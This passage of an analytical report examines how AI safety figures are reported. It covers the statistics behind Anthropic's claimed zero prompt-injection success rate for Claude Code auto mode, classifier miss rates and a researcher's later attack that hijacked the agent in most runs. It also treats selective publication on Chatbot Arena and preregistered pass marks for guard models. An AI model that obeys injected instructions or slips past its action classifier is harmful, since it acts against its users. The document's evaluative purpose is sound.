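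Runs of the same scenario may also be partly correlated. If their correlation is ρ, the 720 runs are worth roughly 720 / (1 + 9ρ) independent ones. That is 720 when ρ is 0, 131 when it is 0.5, and 72 when it is 1. With 131 independent runs, the upper bound is about 2.3%. But a test with no successes gives no estimate of ρ, because every run had the same result, so there is no basis for claiming more than 72 independent runs.

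Scenario counts also affect the comparison with Codex. Its rate of 5.83% is 42 successes in 720 attempts, which could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42, and Anthropic's announcement does not give the number. The difference from Claude's zero would be rather weak evidence that Claude resists such attacks better if the successes came from five scenarios, but very strong evidence if they came from 42.

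Even the 4% bound holds only for scenarios like the 72. It treats them as a random sample of the attacks users will meet, but nobody has a list of those attacks to sample from. Anthropic warns in the same July system card that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. A better attacker can also greatly change the result on the same scenarios. In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the security firm Gray Swan ran two automated attackers against Opus 5 on one set of 40 coding scenarios. The older attacker succeeded at least once in 11 of them, and a new one with longer and more varied training succeeded in all 40. Those tests used the probes but not the classifier that judges actions, so they are not results for auto mode. Anthropic also considers the new attacker unrealistically strong because it trained on the test scenarios.

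### The classifier's published miss rates

Anthropic has published much less flattering figures for the classifier itself:

| Test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (March) | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data (March) | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers (August) | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, after fixes (August) | 7% |

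Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number", but it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The August announcement includes the 11% and the 7% but not the 17%.

These miss rates are consistent with the zero attack rate. A miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through, and a prompt injection must first get the model to attempt such an action. If that happened in 0.09% of attempts and the classifier missed one dangerous action in ten, about one attempt in 11,000 would succeed, and a test of 720 attempts would almost certainly find no successes. But if an attacker can reliably steer the model, only the classifier remains to stop the attack, so the miss rates better indicate how often attacks would succeed.

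An outside evaluation had already found much higher miss rates on a harder kind of task. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). One reason is that the classifier never sees edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did see, it still missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked. Ji and colleagues say that their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. They tested the version available in spring, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since. Their abstract gives the interval, the scope and the caveat about workload alongside the headline figure,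 which is more context than Anthropic gave for its zero.

### The later attack and Anthropic's reply

In late August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an approach outside the test set had worked against Opus 5 in auto mode in 60% to 80% of runs, in samples of five runs each, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three, three and four successes out of five. These samples are too small to estimate the rate precisely, since three out of five is compatible with anything from about 15% to 95%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* had already described a working attack on auto mode, including with Sonnet 5, before Anthropic published the zero attack rate.

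Anthropic told Rehberger that the feature was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee.

That is consistent with much of what Anthropic had written. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published at the March launch, said that auto mode reduced risk without eliminating it, and recommended using it in isolated environments. The August announcement also says, near the end, that some risk remains and that users should still review high-stakes changes to production systems. But it does not repeat the advice about isolated environments, although Anthropic was about to turn auto mode on for many people who had never chosen it. Its section on prompt injection opens by saying that no attack in an independent evaluation succeeded against any of Anthropic's models. Cat Wu of Anthropic had gone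 further in public a month earlier, saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. People who had heard that would not expect to learn in August that auto mode was a best-effort convenience.

A best-effort classifier may still be the right default. In the study of human reviewers, 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. They blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The study probably makes people look more careless than they are at work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, but the gap is very large. Anthropic's case for changing the default rests mostly on this comparison, so it would still have held if Anthropic had claimed less for the zero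 attack rate.

### A rate and a single targeted failure

Anthropic has a reasonable objection to printing "0%" and "80%" side by side. Trajectory Labs ran a fixed set of attacks and counted every outcome. A researcher looking for a weakness tries ideas until one works, then measures how reliably it works. The 80% figure therefore leaves out the ideas that failed and gives only the chance that this particular attack succeeds against someone who encounters it. Rehberger seems to agree, as he described his results as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. The attacks may also differ in kind. Trajectory Labs tested classic prompt injection, and Willison, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), accepted a reader's point that this attack was something else.

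So the later result does not show that the published rate was wrong. It does refute the claim that Anthropic had mitigated nearly every attack, if "nearly" excludes only attacks that rarely work. It also affects how long the rate stays useful, because attackers can copy a method that works. Suppose one attack in ten used the new method, two thirds of those succeeded, and all other attacks failed. The overall success rate would be about 6.7%, above even the 4% bound, although nothing about the original 72 scenarios had changed.

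### What fair reporting would have required

Anthropic had already put much of the scope on the page in August. The announcement gives the number of scenarios and runs, the software versions, and the fact that the attacks came from work on an older model. It lacks an interval and any warning beside the zero that the attacks had not been adapted to auto mode. Two or three sentences would have been enough:

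No attack succeeded in 72 scenarios, each run ten times (Claude Code 2.1.205, July 2026). Attacks could still succeed in as many as 4% of similar scenarios. The tested attacks were developed against an older model, not against auto mode.

This kind of reporting is not unusual. Anthropic's system cards list both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), a paper on security software for agents, reports zero false alarms in 10,000 samples, with a 95% upper bound of 0.038% on the false alarm rate. However, its samples came from templates, so they may repeat one another much as the ten runs do, and the bound may therefore be too low.

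Rehberger's report did not strictly require Anthropic to issue a correction, because nobody disputes that the 720 attempts failed. A dated note would have been fair, though, and the company has a habit of writing them. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records one benchmark score changing from 70.7% to 70.6%. The card for Fable 5.1 explains that Gray Swan had mislabelled some earlier runs, and gives corrected results. It also discloses one successful attack on Fable 5, which is one of the three models with a published zero. The attack succeeded in auto mode in one of 110 browser scenarios, after the system had passed the request to an older model.

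Anthropic updated the August announcement on 22 October to say that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps. It did not change the zero attack rate or mention the browser result or Rehberger's.

A vendor can't be expected to annotate its figures every time someone posts a claim online. A workable rule might require a note when an attack succeeds against a current version at its default settings, the attack causes the kind of harm the headline figure covers, and the vendor doesn't dispute that it works. Rehberger's report appears to qualify, since Anthropic's reported reply was about what auto mode promises, not whether the attack had succeeded. The note could give the date, version and number of runs but leave out the method, which would make it less useful to attackers. It should report the result separately from the 720 attempts, because combining ten successes in fifteen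 runs of a chosen attack with the results of a fixed test would produce a rate that doesn't accurately describe the attack or the test.

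## Private testing and selective publication on Chatbot Arena

An accurate published score can mislead if it is the best of many and the rest stay private. In early 2025, Meta tested 27 unreleased language models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by popular vote, and did not have to publish each one's score. This case involves chatbots rather than safety classifiers, but outsiders have documented it unusually well, and the same arithmetic applies to any developer that can choose which of several scores to publish.

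### How the ranking works

A visitor to the site types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or for a tie. The operators then fit all the votes to the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that also serves to rank players in sports and games. It gives each model *i* a strength βᵢ such that

probability that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)),

and the published figure is a rescaled strength:

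Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β.

Ignoring ties, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and a model rated 13 points above should win about 52%.

Different visitors would have voted differently, so every score has random error. When two models are evenly matched, each vote provides Fisher information of 1/4 about β. The standard error of β after *n* votes is therefore 2/√*n*, or 347.4/√*n* on the Arena scale. After 3,000 votes, it is about 6.3 points.

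### What the audit found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about two million votes with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 providers. Unreleased models do not appear in the operators' published data, so the researchers looked for them on the site. Between January and March 2025, their script entered 5,864 contests and asked the models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes in contests where a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the ranking. The researchers traced 64 unreleased models to ten providers and could not identify another 14. Meta had 27, Google ten and Amazon seven. They found none from academic laboratories.

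These counts rely on the models' descriptions of themselves, so a few may be wrong. The three months also ended just before Meta released its Llama 4 models, which probably makes Meta look more exceptional than it was. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, which is the more important gap. They showed that a provider could test many variants and publish only the best, but not that Meta chose its public entry this way. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the provider with 27 private variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

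In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Chatbot Arena's operators said that the Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

### The best of 27 scores

Suppose that 27 variants are equally good and that each score has the same standard error. Some variants will score too high by luck and others too low, and the provider publishes the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the average excess of the best score over the truth depends only on the number of variants and the standard error:

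| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In Arena points, at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 |

Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, an upper bound of √(2 ln *N*) standard errors for *N* variants, which gives 17.7 points for 50 variants. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the figure at about 11, so the two sides differ by only a few points for identical variants.

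Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. LMArena objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. The overlap supports the researchers' point, because a provider that could choose which score to publish would have gained 17 points and four places from noise.

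The main dispute is about variants that differ in quality. In the researchers' simulation, testing 20 such variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper gives an inconsistent figure of about 100 points for ten variants. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that this increase combines real differences in quality with measurement error. They argue that only the part due to measurement error is bias, because the leaderboard is working as intended when a provider picks a variant that really is better.

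Singh and colleagues give an example in which the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 27 variants and 3,000 votes each, the top scorer will on average score 42 points above the family's mean. About 38 of those points come from the model being better and about four from luck. On this point the operators are largely right, and 50 points greatly overstates how wrong the published score would be.

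But "better" here means that Arena's voters prefer it. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena conversations from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate against a Llama model from 23.5% to 49.9% on 500 Arena prompts, while its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena points out that a language model judged the answers, not human voters, so the size of the gain may not carry over to the live site. Even so, the experiment shows how a developer can greatly improve a model's results on one source of prompts without improving them elsewhere.

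### What the operators changed

LMArena denied favouring any provider. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It also promised to say so explicitly in a future version of the policy, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear.

Singh and colleagues asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. The operators adopted neither. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated April 2026) still lets providers test several variants anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number of variants beside the winner's score. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

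However, when a provider releases a model it tested anonymously, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The provider didn't use the new votes to choose the model, so they have no selection bias, but the old votes will still inflate the score if Arena still counts them. For the best of 27 equally good variants, adding 2,000 new votes to the original 3,000 would reduce the average excess from about 13 points to about eight, whereas a score based only on the new votes would have no average excess.

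Two other Arena rules would suit safety classifiers well. Once Arena starts testing a publicly available model, the provider cannot stop the test or withhold the score. A provider that wants a score listed shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

### Choosing among guards and among test sets

A vendor of guard models has the same opportunity. Suppose it trains 27 versions of a guard, tests them all on one external test set and releases the version with the best result. Because all versions face the same prompts, their results tend to be too high or too low together, which reduces the excess. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the figures in the table should be multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the best of 27 results exceeds the true catch rate by 1.4 standard errors instead of 2.0. For a guard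 with a true catch rate of 70%, tested on 200 attacks, that is between four and five percentage points.

Using a test set to decide which model to sell seems tolerable, but the result is then no longer an external validation. The vendor needs another test set, one it has not yet used, for the figure it publishes.

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried, so in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many it could have tried before its lead stops being statistically convincing. They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed sets of questions. If the scores of hidden variants had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.56, the top model's lead would remain convincing with 13 to 17 of them, but not with 27. Of 394 comparisons between models from different providers ranked next to each other, 391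 were too close to be statistically convincing even with no hidden variants. Buyers comparing two safety classifiers should therefore check the margin of error before they consider selection.

Choosing which test set to report is worse than choosing which model to report. Suppose a vendor runs one finished guard on five external sets of 200 attacks each and publishes only the best result. If the guard's true catch rate is 70% on all five, the best result will average about 74%. In practice some sets are easier than others. If the true catch rates have a standard deviation of ten points around 70%, the best result will average about 82% and the worst about 58%. Larger test sets would hardly help, because most of this spread comes from real differences between the sets, not sampling error.

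The operators' defence fails when a vendor chooses among test sets. A provider that picks the best of 27 chatbots usually gives the public a better chatbot, at least by Arena's measure, but picking the easiest of five test sets improves neither the guard nor its performance on the buyer's traffic. Scores can also vary across test sets far more than in this example. Sentinel, the injection detector, did well on attacks in e-mails and failed on those in tables.

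Arena measures which answers people prefer, so a 13-point excess there can't be converted into missed attacks or false alarms by a safety classifier. The excess in standard errors does apply to classifiers, but calculating it requires knowing how many results the vendor had to choose from.

### The file drawer

Researchers call this habit the file drawer, after the place where disappointing studies end up. Related practices include comparing a model only with weak rivals, choosing the benchmark after seeing the results, and putting the best result in the main table and the others in an appendix. Overclaiming often follows, as when a company tests a guard on one collection of jailbreaks and advertises protection against jailbreaks in general. A developer can do all of this without reporting a false number, and some of it without intending to deceive.

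In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue that reviewers judge a paper's worth by predictive performance, which gives researchers little reason to publish methods that do not beat the best existing ones. Researchers abandon these methods, and others waste time and computing power trying them again. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues distinguish new methods that bring no improvement from established methods that do worse than people expected. A failed external test of a commercial guard belongs to the second group, which they think journals and conferences already accept more readily. But their proposals are aimed at academics who want to publish negative results and cannot, whereas vendors can already publish bad results on their own websites and need a reason to do so.

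Selective publication can have a large effect on the literature. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 articles that applied machine learning to equations of fluid flow. In 93% of them, the authors claimed that their methods beat traditional ones, and 79% of those claims rested on weak comparisons.

How often do companies leave unfavourable results out when they release a model? The recent studies come at this question indirectly:

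- Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 developers' reports from the time of release and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. The developers reported little on social impacts such as bias and environmental cost, and less over time on those two. In interviews, developers said that such disclosures get low priority unless they help adoption or a rule demands them. This measures what companies left unreported, which includes tests they never ran.
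- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' estimated abilities on nine benchmarks that leading laboratories report with those on ten that they do not. It found no statistically significant sign of strategic reporting or of tuning to the reported benchmarks. With so few benchmarks, a moderate effect could have escaped notice.
- *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes an attempt to infer the bias from which datasets research papers report. Eight of 13 statistical fits broke down, and the others did not agree even on its direction.

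The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that reporting on safety tests can be biased in both directions. Developers' reports may omit attacks that nobody ran or results that are awkward to disclose, while academics have more to gain from publishing a successful attack than a failed one. A buyer therefore cannot correct a vendor's figures simply by averaging them with its critics' figures.

Counting unpublished tests directly would require access to companies' internal records, because such tests normally leave no trace outside the company. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants only because strangers were voting on them on a public website. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models. A guard vendor runs its tests on its own computers, so a duty to publish every external result would be hard to enforce unless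 vendors registered their tests before running them or let someone inspect their records.

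## Pass marks fixed before the external test

If vendors had to register their external tests in advance, outsiders would notice when a result never appeared. But a vendor could still decide that a result was good enough after seeing it. A generalization gate prevents this by setting a pass mark on external data before anyone examines the data. Whether the classifier meets that mark determines what the vendor may claim or release.

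### How a gate works

For a safety classifier, the steps are:

1. Name the external data, the metric, the pass mark and the number of cases.
2. Freeze the model, its operating threshold and any processing of its input.
3. Record the criteria with a timestamp that the vendor cannot change.
4. Write down which claim each possible outcome permits.
5. Open the external data once and run the test.
6. Publish the outcome and every departure from the plan.

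The British AI Security Institute's safeguard template also has developers state their requirements before they present evidence.

Developers register a complex model after building it because they make too many choices during training to plan them all. Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of machine learning models*, recommend that developers finish the model, publicly deposit its weights and processing steps, and only then collect the external data. They call a model deposited this way a registered model. They also warn that an external test with too few cases may be inconclusive, and that a weak model needs more cases than a strong one to show that it works at all.

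A company that wants to keep its weights secret can publish a hash of them, a short string computed from the file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, so anyone who later receives the file can check that it is the original. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting information, hashed the system, its competitors, the data and the scoring program before each external test. But a hash does not show when the file was written, so the date has to come from someone other than the vendor. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), which tested rules for letting a language model stop reasoning early, discloses that its plan was hashed in the project's own files and not deposited with a registry.

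That study also shows why the plan should state the permitted claims. The researchers had promised that if no rule passed a gate, they would report that as a finding, and no rule passed the strictest gate. Without the promise, they could have lowered the pass mark until a rule passed.

Software can enforce part of the fifth step. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models of fluid flow, the program would not open some of the test sets unless the registered plan was in place and unmodified. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026), on three biology models, used hashes to fix the labels and the division of the data as well, so nobody could relabel awkward cases later. For the last step, *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) has a rule that any unrecorded departure voids the gate. It also discloses that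 the researchers drafted one plan while the test was running, but before they had read any results.

### A worked gate for a guard model

A pass mark must specify whether it applies to the observed rate or to the lower bound of the confidence interval. Suppose a vendor registers the requirement that its guard catch at least 80% of 400 external attacks at its normal operating threshold. The guard catches 330, or 82.5%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 86%. It passes if the observed rate must reach 80% and fails if the lower bound must. A vendor that hadn't specified which one applied would naturally choose the observed rate after seeing this result.

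With the usual Wilson interval, the lower bound clears 80% when

(observed rate − 0.80) / √(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) ≥ 1.96,

which requires an observed rate of at least 83.9%, or 336 attacks caught. The two rules lead to different mistakes:

| True catch rate | Chance of passing if 320 catches are enough | Chance of passing if 336 are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 78% | 18% | 0.2% |
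| 80% | 53% | 2% |
| 85% | over 99% | 74% |
| 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

The lenient rule passes a guard with a true rate of 78% almost one time in five. The strict rule rarely passes that guard, but it fails a guard with a true rate of 85% about one time in four. Increasing the test to about 620 attacks would give the 85% guard a 90% chance of passing. With 1,000 attacks, an observed rate of 82.5% would just satisfy the strict rule. For a safety claim the strict rule seems better, because the vendor can pay for more test cases, while the buyer bears the consequences of a wrong pass. These figures assume independent attacks. If the 400 attacks were 40 ideas reworded ten times each, the interval would be wider, as with the repeated runs in the test of Claude Code.

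One regulatory trial applied its pass marks to the observed rates, not to the lower bounds of their confidence intervals. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, at ten primary care sites. The maker locked the system before the test. The pass marks, which the study team had discussed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared). Specificity was 90.7% and its lower bound was 88.3%, both above the mark. Sensitivity was 87.2%, but its interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the lower bound was below the mark. The FDA authorised the system. The paper also reports that an almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, so readers can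 see the internal and external results together.

Missing results can also decide whether a system passes. Forty of the trial's participants had no completed expert grading to compare with the system's answer. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the 85% mark but still high enough to rule out the trial's separate hypotheses of inferior performance. Guards have a similar problem when they return no usable label. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens (word fragments) of output, and none gave a valid safety score in 100 attempts. A plan should specify in advance that an attack without a valid label counts as missed, unless the system blocks it anyway.

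The gate also needs a limit on false alarms. For example, the vendor might require the guard to flag no more than 2% of 2,000 harmless external prompts, and treat the test as failed if the guard misses either mark.

### A detector that never fired

Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, worked with a small language model that answers puzzles about cause and effect in simulated worlds. Each puzzle asks what would happen if someone changed one variable. In some worlds the data are misleading, and the model tends to follow a correlation even when the true effect runs the opposite way. Its activations nevertheless contain information about the true causes. Xun built a detector to predict from these activations whether a world's data were misleading. If the detector fired, another component would adjust the activations to correct the answer.

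Before the final test, Xun fixed five criteria and wrote the sentence to publish in case of failure. The system failed three of them:

| Criterion | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining pull towards the misleading answer | At most 0.08 | 0.382 | Failed |
| Stable response to the size of the true effect | Change of at most 0.10, correlation above 0.40 | 0.0 and 0.63 | Passed |
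| Answers in the wrong direction | At most 14 of 27, with a significant improvement | 25 of 27, no improvement | Failed |
| Damage to answers about ordinary worlds | At most 0.05 | About 0.004 | Passed |
| Detector firing on ordinary worlds | At most 2% | 6.9% to 7.3% | Failed |

The detector looked safe in calibration because it never fired on an ordinary world in the validation data. In the final test, it fired on about 7% of the answers about ordinary worlds, where a correction could only do harm, and on none of the 2,400 answers about misleading worlds. Those 2,400 answers came from only 50 worlds, but even 50 independent cases with no alarms would put the upper bound on the detector's true firing rate for misleading worlds at about 6%.

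The lack of false alarms in calibration was weak evidence because Xun used only eight of the 40 calibration worlds for validation. If each ordinary world had a 7% chance of setting off the detector, eight of them would produce no false alarms more than half the time. If the plan had set a minimum sample size, this weakness would have been clear before the final test.

The system's success on the stability criterion also means little. The detector never fired on the misleading worlds, so the system behaved there exactly like the uncorrected model. None of the five criteria required the detector to fire when it was needed. Xun recorded how often it did so only as a diagnostic, and at first wrongly concluded that the correction had changed the answers without improving them. The records of individual answers then showed that the correction had never run. Any guard in which a low-compute first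 stage decides whether to run a more thorough second stage can fail in this way, so its pass criteria should include the first stage's catch rate.

Xun then registered another test, which applied a correction to every answer without consulting the detector. At full strength, the correction reduced the pull towards the misleading answer from 0.382 to 0.264, still more than three times the permitted amount, so under the plan Xun could not run the next experiment. The test used one small model on an artificial task, so the results are not evidence about commercial guards. The record-keeping also would not stop a vendor with a motive to cheat, because Xun kept the log and used MD5, an old type of hash for which a determined person can construct two different files with the same hash.

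### Predictions that reversed in other cells

Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026), in *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?*, studied experiments with CRISPRi, a technique for reducing the activity of chosen genes in living cells. Their model used the measured state of the treated cells to predict how strongly the treatment had affected the targeted gene. Its inputs came from Geneformer, a large model pretrained on single-cell data. They trained their model on experiments with 140 genes in human stem cells and ran the internal test on 93 other genes in the same kind of cell.

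The internal gate required Geneformer's inputs to give better predictions than random numbers put through the same procedure, and they did. The predictor's *R*² (the share of variation in the outcome that it explained) was about 0.15, while the random numbers' was below zero. The difference was 0.1645, with a 95% interval from 0.1375 to 0.1920. This was a low mark, but if the predictor had missed it, the researchers could not, under the plan, have described a poor external result as a failure to transfer, because there would have been no internal success to transfer.

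The external test used two experiments on other kinds of cells. Shoeibi and Yousefi measured rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the real one, 0 when the two are unrelated and −1 when the order is reversed. The results were −0.139 and −0.267, and both 95% intervals were entirely below zero. Genes predicted to have stronger effects therefore tended to show somewhat weaker ones. On this measure, the model did worse than random numbers, which gave correlations close to zero. The internal gate used a different measure, so the drop in performance can't be expressed as a single number.

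The cause remains unknown. A simpler summary of gene activity failed about as badly, so the problem is not specific to Geneformer. In the stem-cell data, but not the external data, the outcome was strongly correlated (0.705) with the number of cells measured for each gene. The model may have learned to recognise well-sampled genes, much as the hip-fracture model learned the circumstances of the X-ray. Shoeibi and Yousefi chose not to test this explanation directly because they would have been designing the analysis after seeing the external results.

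The researchers are unusually frank about how much their plan proves. They use "pre-registered" to mean an internal plan, not an entry in a public registry. The plan has sixteen numbered amendments, four of which predate the first documented look at the external outcomes, the last by about 37 minutes. The evidence for this order comes from unsigned records on the researchers' own computer. These records have a 28-hour gap and cannot rule out an earlier, unrecorded look. A public timestamp would have established when the plan existed, but showing that the researchers had not already seen the data would have required someone else to hold it.

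Shoeibi and Yousefi had also predicted in writing that the external correlations would be negative or indistinguishable from zero, so the failure confirmed their prediction and gave them a publishable result. Neither they nor Xun reported having a product whose sales depended on passing. The two studies show that researchers can set a pass mark in advance and report a failure in full, but they are weak evidence that a vendor would do the same voluntarily.

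### Departures from the plan

Most plans change, so researchers would soon ignore a gate that allowed no departures from the plan. Leong's study, first published in June 2026, shows how to disclose them. Leong tested methods for detecting changes in a safety classifier's inputs, using four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3. The registered plan called for 3,600 combinations of classifier, type of change and other settings, but Leong ran 800. Leong states in the abstract's first sentence about the results that they come from a reduced subset. Leong also replaced one of the planned classifiers because of access problems.

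Four later experiments shrank too:

| Experiment | Planned | Run |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker that also tries to evade a second classifier | 100 prompts per setting | 20 |
| Small changes in the inputs | 500 normal and 100 changed streams | 50 and 20 |
| Mixed everyday traffic | At least 5,000 prompts | 3,768 |
| Attacks refined by repeated attempts | 100 prompts, 100 rounds each | 30 prompts, 20 rounds |

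Because the samples were so much smaller, Leong reclassified these results as exploratory, meaning they suggest hypotheses but do not confirm them. A vendor could follow the same rule. If it planned to test 400 attacks and ran only 80, it could publish the result but not claim to have passed the gate.

Leong's paper lists nineteen corrections to the previous version and reports that the history of the project's files was rewritten in September 2026 to remove details of the computers used. It says that the plans themselves are byte-for-byte unchanged, and cites a separate file that links the old records to the new ones. Nothing suggests impropriety, but the episode shows that a developer can alter the dated history of its own files, so a vendor's repository is a poor place to keep the only copy of a plan.

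Departures in the vendor's favour matter most, and a vendor with a release date would find them harder to refuse. *Enmo Safety* (2026), which describes a set of safeguards for language models, reports a case where researchers refused one. Their rule was to reject any redesign that increased unsafe results on any model. They rejected the best candidate because it raised one model's unsafe results from two to three, although it reduced that model's failures from 23 to 21. In a later test on held-out data, the same candidate had no unsafe results on another model. The researchers concluded that their rule might be too strict for such small samples, but they left the candidate rejected because confirming it would require more unseen data.

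### How vendors could game a gate

A vendor that writes its own gate can choose an easy external set. Attacks from an old public collection, for instance, may formally count as external but closely resemble the training data. The best safeguard is for a buyer, regulator or independent laboratory to choose the data. Failing that, the plan could name several sets and apply the pass mark to the worst result. Running a simple keyword filter on the same set would also help, because if the filter passes, the test reveals little about the classifier.

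A pass mark set too low is easier to spot if the vendor has to publish it. If a vendor advertises its guard at 95% but registers an external pass mark of 60%, readers can ask why the mark is so much lower. The mark should depend on the intended use, such as how many missed attacks the operator can tolerate and how many alarms its reviewers can handle, not on the score the vendor expects.

Unregistered trial runs are harder to detect. Suppose a guard truly catches 78% of attacks, and the vendor privately tests it on five independent samples of 400 and registers only the one that went well. Under the lenient rule in the worked example, the chance that at least one sample passes is about 64%, compared with 18% for a single test. Under the strict rule, the chance with five samples is about 1%. Using the lower bound therefore helps against this practice, but it does not stop a vendor from adjusting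 the guard to the test data until it passes.

Having an outside party hold the test data stops this, or at least slows it down. The US standards agency NIST has tested face recognition programs on sequestered images, which developers have not seen. GCN (2018), a trade magazine, quotes Grother of NIST as calling this the gold standard because it reduces opportunities to cheat. NIST also runs the programs itself, which matters for guards because a vendor that hosts the guard on its own servers could record every test prompt.

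A vendor can gradually learn what secret test data contain from repeated scores, without ever seeing the data. NIST generally lets developers submit a program only once every four months, partly to limit how quickly they can tune it to the test. A custodian also needs to replace the data from time to time. Secret data can still be a poor match for a particular buyer's traffic.

Finally, a vendor whose guard fails could make a trivial change to it, rename it and try again. The registration should therefore identify the model by its hash and list every earlier version tested against the gate, with the results. Each new version should face new data. *Don't Pick a Winner* prepared a new sealed test for each version of its system, which is sound practice but expensive when experts have to write and label the prompts.

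All these countermeasures fail if the vendor can leave a registered test unpublished. The registry has to be public, or at least open to a regulator, and someone has to follow up on missing results. Clinical trials offer evidence that registration can change what gets published.

### The debate over preregistration in predictive modelling

Preregistration, or recording a research plan before carrying it out, spread in psychology, medicine and economics before it drew much attention in machine learning. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, adapted it with a two-part form. Before training, researchers state the question, the outcome, the data, the metrics and the comparison methods. Before opening the test data, they describe the finished model, say whether anyone has already accessed them and list any changes to the first part.

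The main argument for preregistration is that researchers can make a result look better without noticing. Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicted whether a post would be shared at least ten times was right almost 100% of the time, mainly because few posts reach that number. A model that used the same data to predict the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first result as a success and drop the second. Preregistration also lets readers distinguish planned analyses from later ones, and may alert them to results that were never published.

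Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the form while predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Five saw benefits in it. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three described steps that reused the test data, which could invalidate the reported score unless they disclosed the reuse. The researchers had explained the form's purpose shortly before. The sample is tiny and comes from one university, but it suggests that honest people reuse test data out of habit and that filling in a form does not stop them.

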